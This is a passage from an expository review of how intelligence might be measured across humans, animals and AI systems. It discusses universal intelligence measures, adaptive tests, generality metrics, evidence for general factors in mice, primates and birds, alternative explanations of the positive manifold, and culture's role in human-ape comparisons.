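The same construction undermines the intelligence scores. Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI built on one reference machine can score almost as low as possible when the tester uses another. The tester can also keep AIXI fixed and choose the measure's weights so that it scores badly. Suppose 99 percent of the weight goes to an environment in which AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and every other first move leads to full reward. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.99. Every computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent,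 is "entirely subjective".

The obvious reply is to allow only natural reference machines. Legg and Hutter anticipated the problem in 2007 and suggested limiting the reference machine's complexity. They expected that switching between simple machines would have little effect on the ranking of highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to derive one in 2010 from how easily universal machines simulate each other, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

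Another proposal is to require short translators between the chosen machine and some standard one. This only moves the choice to the standard machine, and it may not exclude much. If a dogmatic prior punishes departures from a favoured policy whenever the agent expects more than one thousandth of the maximum reward, the rigged machine needs only about ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. Translating in the other direction takes more bits, but the number depends partly on the length of the favoured policy, so a machine rigged in favour of a simple policy is harder to rule out.

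Leike and Hutter also discuss making agents explore more than they would under their priors alone. This can free an agent from a dogmatic prior, though it may have to take actions that it knows will probably lose it a lot of reward. Extra exploration doesn't help the measure, because a tester still has to decide how much weight to give each environment.

These worst-case results show that the formula alone can't guarantee an absolute scale. They don't show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would change whether a person scores as more intelligent than a chess program. The results support Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that any weighting of tasks is arbitrary, but they don't support the human standard in particular, because a reference machine's bias need not favour humans.

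### Estimating a quantity that nobody can compute

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could calculate Υ exactly, because like Chollet's formula it depends on the lengths of shortest programs. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. They can't check a sequence for every possible regularity either, so in practice they run a number of statistical tests. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

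This is a fair defence of the definition, but anyone who wants to compare an octopus with a computer program still needs scores that can be calculated. Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random, testing the agent in each, and weighting the results by program length. In place of program length alone, they suggest measures of complexity such as Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A computer can calculate Kt, and a short program that runs for a billion years no longer counts as simple.

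Hernández-Orallo had already used Kt in the C-test, a set of letter puzzles from the late 1990s. In a puzzle of complexity 9, the test-taker has to find the letter that follows a, d, g, j (the answer is m). In one of complexity 12, the letters are a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because two series alternate, one running backwards through the alphabet and the other forwards in steps of two. Each puzzle's complexity was calculated before anyone had tried to solve it. In an IQ test, by contrast, a question counts as hard because many people get it wrong.

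Legg and Hutter describe the C-test as the only formal definition of intelligence that had by then produced a usable test. Their main criticism is that the subject predicts what comes next but never has to act on an environment and deal with the consequences.

### Tests that adapt to the subject

*The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) criticises existing tests for lacking a mathematical foundation or being inapplicable to some kinds of system, and says most have both faults. Universal psychometrics is an attempt to correct this, and aims to evaluate the cognitive abilities of any person, animal, machine or group.

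Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, distinguish a task from its interface, the means by which the subject receives the problem and gives an answer. The task must stay the same for everyone, but the interface should suit the subject. They give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose slow and limited means of output would have severely hindered him on a conventional intelligence test. Comparative psychologists face similar problems whenever they choose a reward or apparatus for a particular species.

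A fair interface must neither add information about the task nor hide any. One way to guarantee this is to require a one-to-one translation between the original problem and what the subject sees. But such a translation can still solve part of the problem. If we replace the numerals in an addition problem with rows of dots, for instance, the subject can push the rows together and count. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that the computation used in a translation may also need limits.

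Speed raises the same issue. Ayumu, a chimpanzee, could note the positions of nine numerals after seeing them for 60 milliseconds, whereas many people struggle to note even one. Plants, if they have any cognition, operate far more slowly than animals. A test at one fixed speed will therefore miss abilities in some subjects. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed an "anytime" test, which a tester can stop at any point, though the result becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. It starts with simple environments and very fast interaction, then adjusts both complexity and speed to the subject's results. The score reflects how far the subject gets, rather than an average over all environments.

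In the more general version, a universal test tries many speeds and levels of detail and keeps the subject's best result:

universal score = maximum, over all configurations, of the score on the same set of tasks

The measure is a maximum over test configurations, so any real test gives only a lower bound. A better configuration might always exist, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note that researchers may need decades to find the right one for an animal. The search is harder if the tester doesn't know what the subject finds rewarding, and hardest if the tester hasn't recognised that there is a subject, as could happen with a swarm whose members show no intelligence individually. Under this approach, a low score is therefore only weak evidence that a subject lacks ability, although a high score is good evidence of ability.

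Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a prototype test on people and on some classical reinforcement-learning programs. Both did the same exercises, which the people saw as pictures and the programs received as data. The people did not clearly outperform the programs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo offer several explanations: the prototype didn't adapt to the subject, its patterns were simple, it had no noise, and it left out social behaviour. They conclude that the prototype may well have been universal but did not measure intelligence properly.

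That conclusion is sensible, since hardly anyone believes that those programs were as intelligent as people. But it shows how a measure that refers to no species can still depend on one. The formula contained no human scores, yet the researchers expected humans to come out ahead, and when humans did not clearly win, they concluded that the test was at fault. They were using human behaviour to check whether the test measured the right thing. If researchers always reject results in which humans do badly, they will never discover that humans are less intelligent than they supposed.

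### Separating generality from capability

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) divides general intelligence into capability and generality. Capability is how far a subject gets as tasks become harder. Generality is how consistently it solves the tasks below that level. A simple assistant that does every easy job has low capability and high generality, while a program that solves some hard problems but fails on trivial ones has high capability and low generality.

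Both come from a curve that shows the subject's success rate at each level of difficulty. Capability is the area under the curve. Generality is the reciprocal of a quantity called spread:

spread = √(2M − capability²)

M is the area under a second curve, which plots the success rate at each difficulty multiplied by that difficulty, so successes on harder tasks add more to M. Spread is zero if the subject solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing harder. A normalised version of generality runs from −1 to 1. Here are three invented subjects, on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

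| Results | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Solves half the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Solves nothing up to 5 and everything harder | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

All three would have the same average score on a test with equal numbers of tasks at each level. If difficulty comes from the tasks themselves, one subject's figures don't depend on who else took the test. *g*, by contrast, describes a population, so adding many copies of one peculiar program to the sample could change it.

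Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the two measures to existing results and some new ones. These are six of their analyses.

| Test | Subjects | Source of the difficulty levels | Mean normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Kt complexity | 0.41 |
| Recognising objects | 1,472 people, 5 macaques, 6 types of neural network | Distortion of the image | 0.54 |
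| Remembering odours | 10 rats | Number of odours | 0.28 |
| Physical problems | 53 orangutans | Ranking of results | 0.74 |
| Primate Cognition Test Battery | Humans, chimpanzees, orangutans | A reference distribution | 0.91 |

Two of the letter-series programs, which looked only for regular steps through the alphabet, had high capability but were less general than most of the people tested. They solved some difficult series of that type but failed on easy ones of other types. In the object test, people had both the highest capability and the highest generality. People and macaques did reliably well with the least distorted images, but none of the neural networks did. On a benchmark that compared people with simple reinforcement-learning programs, the two groups had similar capability and the programs were more general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think that humans tend to be more general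 than other animals and the AI systems of the time, but the benchmark result shows that the comparison depends on the test.

The two comparisons that involve apes depend most on a population, because their difficulty levels came from a ranking of results or a reference distribution rather than from any property of the tasks. The high figures of 0.74 and 0.91 therefore can't be compared directly with the rats' 0.28.

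Properties of the tasks don't always give a unique answer about which program is most capable either. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. When they based difficulty on how many similar flowers belonged to a different species, a neural network was the most capable. When they based it on how many yes-or-no steps a decision tree needed to classify the flower, a linear discriminant was the most capable. The flowers and the programs' answers were the same both times. This is a practical counterpart of the reference-machine problem, and it arises without deliberately perverse choices.

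The rats' low score is ambiguous for a related reason. It could mean that rats have patchy memories for odours, or that the number of odours is a poor guide to what rats find difficult. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat mean generality partly as a sign of how well the difficulty measure explains a group's behaviour, which allows for the second reading. To decide between the two, researchers would need a measure of difficulty that suits rats, and the natural way to check one is to see which tasks rats fail. The measure would then depend on a population again, this time of rats.

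## Whether there is one general ability to measure, in humans or in other animals

Any search for the right scale of difficulty assumes that some subjects are more capable than others overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this assumption the linear model of intelligence and reject it. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. Legg and Hutter, whose informal definition is similar, add up an agent's results over all environments. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any such sum requires arbitrary choices.

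Chilson and Schwitzgebel start from the claim that there are enormously many possible goals and environments, and that every creature fails in most of them. People can't detect electric fields in water, and almost all human plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. To turn these successes and failures into one number, someone has to divide tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, and choose a rule for combining the results. Reasonable people could make each of these choices differently. If Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, Chilson and Schwitzgebel write, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. Fourati's rule, which penalises serious weaknesses, is also only one of many possible models.

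They accept that the problem would be less serious if a general ability lay behind performance in many domains, because different models would then be measuring the same thing. But they doubt that there is one and think, like the psychologist Howard Gardner, that people have several more specific capacities. For example, picking out objects in a cluttered scene takes very complex processing, but they see no reason to group it with solving verbal puzzles.

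Even if there is no single correct way to weight different abilities, some comparisons come out the same under any weighting, such as GPT-5 against GPT-4 in Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. The weights matter when each subject is better than the other at something, as with an octopus and a chess program.

How much they matter depends on how strongly the tests correlate. Suppose two psychologists each choose ten tests, with no test in common, and average the results. If any two of the twenty tests correlate at *r*, then

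correlation between the two averages = 10*r* / (1 + 9*r*)

When *r* is 0.4, the two averages correlate at 0.87, so the psychologists will rank people in much the same order even though they chose completely different tests. When *r* is 0.1, the correlation drops to 0.53, and when *r* is zero the two rankings are unrelated. An arbitrary composite is therefore fairly harmless in a population with a strong positive manifold. People show a strong positive manifold, at least on human tests. Researchers have to test other animals to find out whether they do too, and whether the same holds when one species is compared with another.

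### Two kinds of general factor

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed the animal evidence and distinguished two factors. The first, *g*, comes from differences among individuals of one species. If mice that learn mazes quickly also tend to be good at telling odours apart, mice have a *g*. The second, *G*, comes from differences among species averages. If species that are good at remembering hidden food also tend to be good at using tools, there is a *G* among those species.

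Neither implies the other. Here are two invented cases, each with three species, three animals per species and two tests. Each pair of numbers is one animal's scores on the two tests.

| | Species A | Species B | Species C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, individuals | (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) | (4, 6), (5, 5), (6, 4) | (7, 9), (8, 8), (9, 7) |
| Case 1, averages | (2, 2) | (5, 5) | (8, 8) |
| Case 2, individuals | (1, 7), (2, 8), (3, 9) | (4, 4), (5, 5), (6, 6) | (7, 1), (8, 2), (9, 3) |
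| Case 2, averages | (2, 8) | (5, 5) | (8, 2) |

In case 1 the species averages correlate perfectly, so there is a *G*, but within each species the animal that is best at one test is worst at the other, so there is no *g*. In case 2 every species has a perfect *g*, but species that do well on one test do badly on the other, so there is no *G*. Statisticians call this kind of reversal between levels Simpson's paradox.

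The distinction matters for the human standard because the century of test results behind human *g* concerns differences among people. Those results can't show that humans, chimpanzees and crows differ along the same dimension, even if each species has a *g* of its own.

### The search for *g* in monkeys and apes

In *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009), Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, from a laboratory colony. In one task, the experimenter hid a piece of cereal behind barrier A five times and then, in full view, behind barrier B. The monkey had to resist going back to A. Other tasks tested whether the monkeys could reach around a transparent screen, tell quantities apart or grab a swinging raisin.

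The researchers ranked the monkeys on each task and estimated how well a single factor accounted for the rankings. The tasks' loadings ranged from 0.25 for grabbing the raisin to 0.54 for the two barriers. On average, the factor accounted for about 13 percent of a task's variance, compared with 40 percent for the four tests in the British health study.

The positive loadings are weak evidence of a general factor, because Banerjee and colleagues calculated each one as the square root of a share of variance, which cannot be negative. A simulation they ran is more informative. When two monkeys differed on a task, the one with the higher estimated general ability did better 64.5 percent of the time. The researchers analysed 10,000 sets of random scores in a similar way, and only 2.4 percent gave a better result. Tamarins therefore probably have a general factor, but a weak one. Some of the tasks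 were unreliable, which would make any factor look weaker than it is.

The tamarins showed no sign of narrower group factors such as memory or spatial ability, which are easy to find in people. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that measurement error may have hidden them.

Burkart and colleagues describe two studies that gave chimpanzees nearly the same tests and reached opposite conclusions about whether they have a general factor, *g*. Both used the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 tasks about the physical world (space, quantity and cause) and the social world (communication, learning from others and understanding what they intend). In 2010, Esther Herrmann and colleagues analysed the results of 106 chimpanzees on 15 of the tasks and found two factors, one for spatial tasks and another for a mixture of physical and social ones. In 2014, William Hopkins and colleagues tested 99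 chimpanzees on 13 of the tasks and reported a *g*. They found it again when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. They estimated the heritability of *g*, the share of its variation among these chimpanzees due to genetic differences, at about 53 percent.

Much of the disagreement may come from the statistical methods. Herrmann's team used a confirmatory analysis, in which researchers specify beforehand which tasks belong together and then check whether the data fit. Hopkins's team derived the groups from the data and published both a rotated and an unrotated solution. Rotation redistributes the variance among several factors so that each task loads mainly on one of them, which makes clusters of tasks easier to see but can break up a general factor. In Hopkins's data, *g* appeared in the unrotated solution but seemed to be missing from the rotated one. Burkart and colleagues note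 that specialists generally recommend the unrotated form for studies of *g*. That is reasonable for people, in whom *g* is well established, but in a species where its existence is in question, a conclusion that depends on this choice is not very secure.

In a later analysis of Hopkins's data, the tasks' loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.05 to 0.61, so the factor accounted for 37 percent of the variance in one task and almost none in another.

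Herrmann's analysis also included 105 human toddlers and found no *g* in them either, only separate factors for spatial, physical and social tasks. If the method can't detect a general factor in human children, failing to detect one in chimpanzees is little evidence that they lack it. Scores on some tasks also varied very little among the subjects, which makes correlations hard to detect. Alternatively, the human *g* may itself depend on which kinds of test psychologists choose, since standard intelligence tests usually leave out social understanding.

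### Mice, dogs and birds

Laboratory mice provide the best evidence for *g* outside humans. Many of the studies used the same five tasks, in which a mouse learns to fear a signal, avoid something unpleasant, get through a maze, tell odours apart and find its way in a pool of water. According to Burkart and colleagues, *g* usually accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the variance. The table gives examples from their review, mostly of other species.

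| Animals | Number tested | Cognitive tasks | Variance that goes with the first or general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 241 | 5 | 38% |
| Mice (no *g* claimed) | 60 | 6 | 19% |
| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 6 | 48% |
| Border collies | 68 | 6 | 17% |
| Bowerbirds | 21 | 6 | 28% |
| Bowerbirds | 11 | 6 | 44% |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 6 | 34% |

These percentages don't measure how general each species' intelligence is. Researchers calculated them in different ways, and even if six tests were unrelated, their first principal component would account for at least 17 percent of the variance. With only 11 birds, chance alone will usually raise that figure well above 17 percent. The tasks may also be too similar. Federica Amici and colleagues object that the tasks for mice are nearly all spatial, in which case a general factor might reflect little more than spatial ability.

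van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, examined how much the choice of tasks matters. They raised pheasant chicks under identical conditions and gave nine tasks to each of 31 birds. The chicks learned which of two colours marked a hidden mealworm, then had to switch when the other colour became the right one. They also had to remember a location, tear through paper, catch a mealworm moving on the hand of a clock, and reach into a transparent tube from the end instead of pecking at its side.

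The pheasants' performance across all nine tasks showed no significant general factor. The researchers then analysed all 84 possible sets of six tasks, and 14 produced a significant factor, which explained between 28 and 35 percent of the variance. Other researchers have reported similar figures as evidence of *g* in other species. If the team had used only one of those 14 sets, it could have reported *g* in pheasants. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about four of the 84 sets would be expected to produce a significant factor by chance, though the sets overlap too much for this to be an exact test.

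The chicks also performed inconsistently on tasks that should have measured the same ability, such as learning one pair of colours and then another. A single task may therefore be a poor measure even of the specific skill it is meant to test. If so, *g* will be hard to detect even if it exists.

Some birds don't show the positive correlations that *g* summarises. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (Rochais, Schradin and Pillay, 2023) cites studies of Indian mynas and Florida scrub-jays in which individuals that learned a rule well were worse at reversing it. A bird that forms a habit quickly may have more trouble giving it up, so which bird is the better learner depends on whether the rule changes.

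### Comparing species

Robert Deaner and colleagues published two papers on *G* in 2006 and 2007, which Burkart and colleagues summarise. Deaner's team combined earlier experiments on 24 groups of primates, from lemurs and their relatives to great apes. The experiments covered nine kinds of task, including getting around obstacles, using tools and learning to pick the odd one out. A single factor fitted the rankings well, great apes did better than all the other primates, and *G* correlated with brain size.

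The best-known figure from this work, 85 percent, is easy to misread. *A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) describes it as the share of variance that the factor explains. Banerjee and colleagues compare it with their own 64.5 percent, so they take it as the share of pairwise comparisons that the factor predicts correctly. The text of Burkart and colleagues' review also describes it as a rate of correct predictions, although one of their tables labels it variance. If it is a rate of correct predictions, guessing would score about 50 percent. The result is still strong, but it doesn't mean that only 15 percent of the differences among primates are specific to particular tasks.

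In 2011, Simon Reader and colleagues compared 62 primate species using published reports of behaviour instead of experiments. They counted how often members of each species were reported to invent something new, learn from others, use tools, deceive others, or extract hidden food such as nuts and roots. One factor explained 65 percent of the variance, and it correlated with both brain size and Deaner's *G*.

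Amici and colleagues used individual animals' scores instead of species rankings. They tested 99 animals: chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orangutans, spider monkeys, capuchin monkeys and long-tailed macaques. The 17 tasks fell into four domains: inhibition (resisting an obvious but wrong response), memory, transposition (following food hidden under cups that change places) and support (choosing the cloth or string that will bring food within reach).

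They divided the variation in performance into parts:

performance = species effect + species-by-domain effect + error

The species effect is how much better or worse a species does across all the domains, and Amici and colleagues treat it as *G*. The species-by-domain effect is how far a species departs from its overall level in a particular domain. Each effect accounted for 17 percent of the variance, and error accounted for the other 66 percent. When they added differences among individuals to the model, these accounted for less than 4 percent.

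Spider monkeys did best at support tasks and orangutans at inhibition. Chimpanzees and bonobos were especially good at following the moving cups. Great apes did not outperform the monkeys overall.

The error term is large partly because some tasks consisted of a single trial, which is a poor measure of an individual animal. A reanalysis using rankings of species averages raised the species effect to 24 percent and the species-by-domain effect to 32 percent. The general part was therefore a little under half of the systematic difference between species in this analysis, and exactly half in the original one. Different experimenters had tested different species, which could create false differences. But the same experimenter tested all three monkey species, and an analysis of these alone gave a species-by-domain effect of 13 percent.

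Burkart and colleagues suggest that Deaner's team found much more *G* than the 2012 study because its sample of species was more varied. The seven species in the 2012 study all had fairly similar levels of *G* in Deaner's ranking. A sample that runs from lemurs to great apes contains much larger overall differences, which can obscure differences in specific abilities. Amici and colleagues don't find this explanation satisfactory, since a more uniform set of species could also have made *G* easier to detect. They emphasise the choice of tasks. Deaner's set included tool use and learning to discriminate objects, in which great apes do particularly well, but very little on inhibition. Most species had also done only some of the tasks.

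Under either explanation, the share of variance that *G* explains depends on which species and tasks the researchers include. Anyone who wants to use *G* as a scale therefore has no single correct value for that share. IQ is also relative to a reference population, which here is a set of species.

### The case for general intelligence in animals

A statistical factor can exist for many reasons, so Burkart and colleagues distinguish psychometric intelligence, which is whatever *g* or *G* measures, from general intelligence, which is the ability to reason and behave flexibly. The rival hypothesis they consider is that an animal's mind is a collection of modules, each a specialised mechanism that evolved to solve one recurring problem. A bird might have an excellent memory for where it stored food but be unable to use that memory for anything else. Such modules could still produce a general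 factor if they had evolved together.

They argue that the evidence from mice fits general intelligence better. Like people with a high *g*, mice with a high *g* are good at ignoring distractions and holding information in mind. They also do better on harder problems, such as inferring what a new item means by eliminating the familiar ones. Training their working memory raises their *g*.

The researchers who worked with mice also looked for other explanations of *g*. In one experiment on 43 mice, they took 21 other measurements, including running speed, balance, grip strength and signs of fear. General activity, physical condition and direct measures of fear did not explain *g*. Mice with a high *g* did explore more, but drugs that reduced anxiety made mice explore more without improving their learning.

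The argument for *G* is that primates don't show the pattern we would expect if their minds were modular. If every species had its own set of modules for its own way of life, we would expect each to be good at different things, with no stable ranking across tasks. Complex specialised skills also need very little brain tissue, so modularity gives no particular reason to expect a link with brain size. Yet *G* correlates with brain size in primates. It also correlates strongly with a separate measure of self-control, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in *G* among the species compared.

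Burkart and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours some general ability in mice and primates, alongside specialised ones. They admit that researchers have tested *g* much less thoroughly in primates than in mice. At the time of their review, nobody had shown that a monkey's *g* correlated with its working memory, or had systematically ruled out differences in motivation.

Researchers who fail to find *g* tend to blame small samples and noisy measurements. They also suggest that animals with the same general ability may have specialised in different skills while growing up, which would hide the correlations. Each explanation is plausible, but together they make it hard to say what result would count against *g*. In a commentary published with the article, Ruben Arslan and colleagues raised the related problem that it named no animal in which a large enough and well-designed search had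 failed. The pheasant study came out a year later, but its 31 birds are too few to settle the matter.

### Objections to the inference

Other commentators accepted the correlations and rejected the conclusion. David Shuker and colleagues objected that a pattern in test scores tells us little or nothing about the mechanisms that produced it. They offered several ways in which Burkart and colleagues' *G* could arise without any general intelligence:

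- The supposedly different abilities may overlap. Inventing a technique, using a tool and getting at hidden food could all draw on the same specialised skill, and no one has a reliable way of telling where one domain ends and the next begins.
- Primates differ in depth perception and in how well they use their hands. Either could affect performance on many tests.
- Features of a species' way of life go together. Leaf-eating primates generally live in smaller groups, have smaller ranges and use tools less than species with a more varied diet, so separate adaptations to each feature would still correlate.
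- People watching a large group see more animals per hour than people watching a small one. They will record more of every behaviour, including tool use and deception, even if the individual animals are no more inventive.

The point about group size applies to Reader's counts of published reports but not to Deaner's experiments. Since the two factors correlate, group size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Depth perception and skilful hands are harder to dismiss because they could affect both experiments and natural behaviour.

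Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch predicted that researchers would find a *g* in most animal species, whether or not those species have general intelligence. Random changes to a complex system usually make it work worse. A harmful mutation that affects several mental abilities will therefore tend to impair them all, and animals with more such mutations will do worse on most tests. As evidence, they cited a finding that people tend to score lower on tests if they have more stretches of DNA that are identical on both copies of a chromosome. Such stretches allow harmful recessive variants to take effect.

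They thought *G* needed a different explanation, such as differences between species in brain size or in the insulation of nerve fibres, which could affect many separate abilities at once. Mutations that vary between individuals might explain *g* but, in their view, not *G*. So the two factors might have unrelated causes even in a group of species that had both.

Arden and Zietsch also disputed the claim that natural selection has acted mainly on *G*. Selection acts on real traits, and nobody has shown that either factor is one. Some researchers had argued from the chimpanzee data that the tasks with the highest loadings were the most heritable and so had been under the strongest recent selection. Arden and Zietsch replied that, other things being equal, high heritability is evidence against strong recent selection, because strong selection tends to use up the genetic variation that heritability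 depends on.

They were wary of ranking species at all. An intelligent elephant, they remarked, would make a very poor bat.

### How tests can correlate without a general ability

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests could all correlate positively without a general factor behind them. Franck Ramus, who also commented on Burkart and colleagues' paper, revived the argument and applied it to animals. In its simplest form, Thomson's model predicts how strongly tests will correlate if they share some of their underlying processes.

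Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small elements, which might be habits, connections between neurons or simple mental operations. Each works better in some people than in others, and how well one works tells us nothing about how well any other does. A test draws on 500 of them at random, and the score is the sum of how well those 500 work. A second test also draws on a random 500. On average, half of the elements in the first test will be in the second too, so the two tests share 250. Then

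correlation = shared elements / elements in each test = 250 / 500 = 0.5

Any other pair of tests of this kind will also correlate at about 0.5. A psychologist who gave ten of them would find a positive manifold, extract a *g*, and report that it accounted for about half the variance in each test. Yet on average only about one of the 1,000 elements would contribute to all ten tests.

Tests can also draw on different shares of the pool. If one test uses a fraction *p* of the elements and another uses a fraction *q*, the expected correlation is

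√*p* × √*q*

Thomson's formula has the same form as Spearman's rule that the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. In Spearman's data, classics had a loading of 0.958 and music had one of 0.646. On Thomson's account, classics would draw on about 92 percent of the pool (0.958²) and music on about 42 percent (0.646²). Both models predict a correlation of 0.62. We therefore can't tell from a table of correlations whether people differ in one general ability or in a large number of unrelated elements.

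The assumption that all the elements help is important, because an element that improved one score and lowered another, as quick habits may do in mynas, would reduce the correlation between the two tests and could make it negative.

Ramus thinks the same reasoning applies at every level. A gene active in the brain usually affects several brain functions, each brain function affects several mental abilities, and each ability affects several test scores. Even a completely modular mind would have a *g*, because its modules share genes, cells and chemical signals. He extends this to *G* because, when two species diverge, the genes that change will usually affect more than one ability, so the species should differ on more than one test.

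The mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, needs no shared elements. Abilities start out independent in early childhood and then help each other to grow. A good memory makes it easier to learn words, for instance, and knowing more words makes it easier to remember what people say. A simplified version with two abilities shows the effect:

level reached in ability 1 = level it would reach alone + *m* × level reached in ability 2

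The same rule applies to ability 2, and *m* is the strength of the help. Suppose *m* is 0.25 and a child would reach levels of 10 and 6 if the abilities developed separately. With mutual help, the levels reach about 12.3 and 9.1. Across many children whose separate levels are unrelated but equally variable, the final levels of the two abilities will correlate at 2*m*/(1 + *m*²), which is 0.47. A test given early enough would have shown no correlation.

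Burkart and colleagues think species could still differ in general intelligence if mutualism is right, because larger brains take longer to mature and so leave more time for abilities to support each other. Shuker and colleagues reply that this misses the point of the mutualism model, which is that a positive manifold is compatible with many kinds of mind.

*g* still has meaning in these models. In Thomson's, a person's *g* is in effect the sum of how well all the elements in the pool work. This sum is a real quantity that can predict how someone will do on a new test drawing on the same pool, but no single mechanism produces it, much as no single factory produces a country's total output.

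A total of this kind makes sense only for individuals who share the same pool of elements. People have broadly the same kinds of mental process, so comparing their totals is reasonable. An octopus or a machine may have many elements that humans lack, and we would then have to decide how much each kind should count. This is Chilson and Schwitzgebel's problem of weights, which a strong *g* in humans does not solve.

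Michael Woodley of Menie and colleagues raised a similar difficulty for closer relatives. Different abilities may combine into *g* in chimpanzees than in humans, in which case measurement invariance fails and one set of tests can't reveal a factor common to both. They still argued that *g* and *G* are probably the same thing, because toddlers outperformed chimpanzees by more on tasks with higher loadings. But this correlation came close to 1 only after they discarded all but the three tasks on which the children varied most, and a near-perfect correlation among three points is weak evidence.

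### The reply, and a test in the wild

In their reply, Burkart and colleagues agreed that finding a *g* is not enough to establish general intelligence, but they denied that the rival models exclude general abilities. If tests correlate because they all use working memory, then working memory is itself a process that serves many domains, which is the kind of generality they were looking for.

This works well if the shared causes are mostly a few mental processes. It works less well if they are harmful mutations, or thousands of small elements with each test using a different set, because then nothing a psychologist would recognise as an ability is general. The training experiments in mice don't show which of these is true either, because practising one task would improve any other that used the same elements.

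They also proposed testing whether an ability that evolved for one situation works in others. This separates two things that are both called "domains", a type of mental ability, such as memory, and a situation in which an animal uses it, such as finding food. For example, a bird with an outstanding memory for stored food could take a memory test unrelated to storing food. In comparisons so far, abilities have sometimes carried over completely, sometimes partly and sometimes not at all. Such experiments examine flexibility more directly and don't require hundreds of animals.

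They also proposed testing whether *g* predicts how animals fare in real life, as it does in humans. Rochais and colleagues did this with 143 wild striped mice in a South African semi-desert. They tested how long each mouse paid attention to a moving light, and whether it could open lids to get food, push open a door to get back to its nest, and walk around a transparent barrier. They also tested how well it learned which of two doors was unlocked, and how well it adjusted when the researchers swapped the doors. Then they recorded which mice survived the dry season, when food is scarce.

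Mice that were better at solving problems and at getting around the barrier were more likely to survive. Among males, survivors had also adjusted better to the change of doors. A composite score for general intelligance was not linked to survival, so recording only that score would have missed these links. The study covered one population in one harsh environment, and the researchers had to count a mouse as dead if they had neither trapped nor seen it for two months, so some of the missing mice may have moved away.

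## How much of the difference between humans and apes is culture

Researchers comparing species usually treat a test score as a fact about the species. This is risky with humans, because a person who takes a test has both a human brain and years of knowledge passed down to her. She has learned words, numbers and how to follow instructions, and has handled thousands of objects that other people designed. A captive ape has neither the brain nor the knowledge, so when the person does better, the comparison alone can't show whether the brain or the knowledge made the difference.

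To separate the two, an experimenter would need four groups. The scores here are invented.

| | Grew up without human culture | Grew up with human culture |
|---|---|---|
| Ape | 20 | 35 |
| Human | 30 | 90 |

Researchers normally compare an ape raised without human culture, which scores 20 in this example, with a person raised in it, who scores 90. A human upbringing raises the ape's score by 15 points, so culture seems to explain 21 percent of the 70-point gap. But a person who grew up without culture would score 60 points less, which suggests 86 percent. The two figures differ because, in this example, a human brain gains far more from culture than an ape brain does. Neither is wrong, so there is no single correct way to divide the gap between brain and culture.

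It would be unethical to raise children without culture to see what they could do, so researchers have had to rely on toddlers, who have had less exposure to culture than adults, and on the few apes that grew up among people.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested two competing hypotheses in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, larger brains make humans better at every kind of mental work, so humans should be ahead of apes by about the same amount in everything. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans have evolved special social skills for learning from other people, and most of their other advantages develop later through these skills. If the cultural hypothesis is right, there should be an age at which children are already far ahead of apes socially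 but no better at dealing with the physical world.

The researchers gave the Primate Cognition Test Battery to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 in two African sanctuaries, and 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10 at a care centre in Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year and were still years away from school. Herrmann's later search for a general factor used these chimpanzees and children. The table gives the percentage of correct responses for each domain and for some of the tasks.

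| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical domain** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Follow a reward as its container changes place | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Find a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Use a stick to get a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **Social domain** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
| Copy a solution after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Use a person's cues to find a reward | 84 | 63 | 65 |
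| Gesture to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Follow a person's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Work out what a person was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

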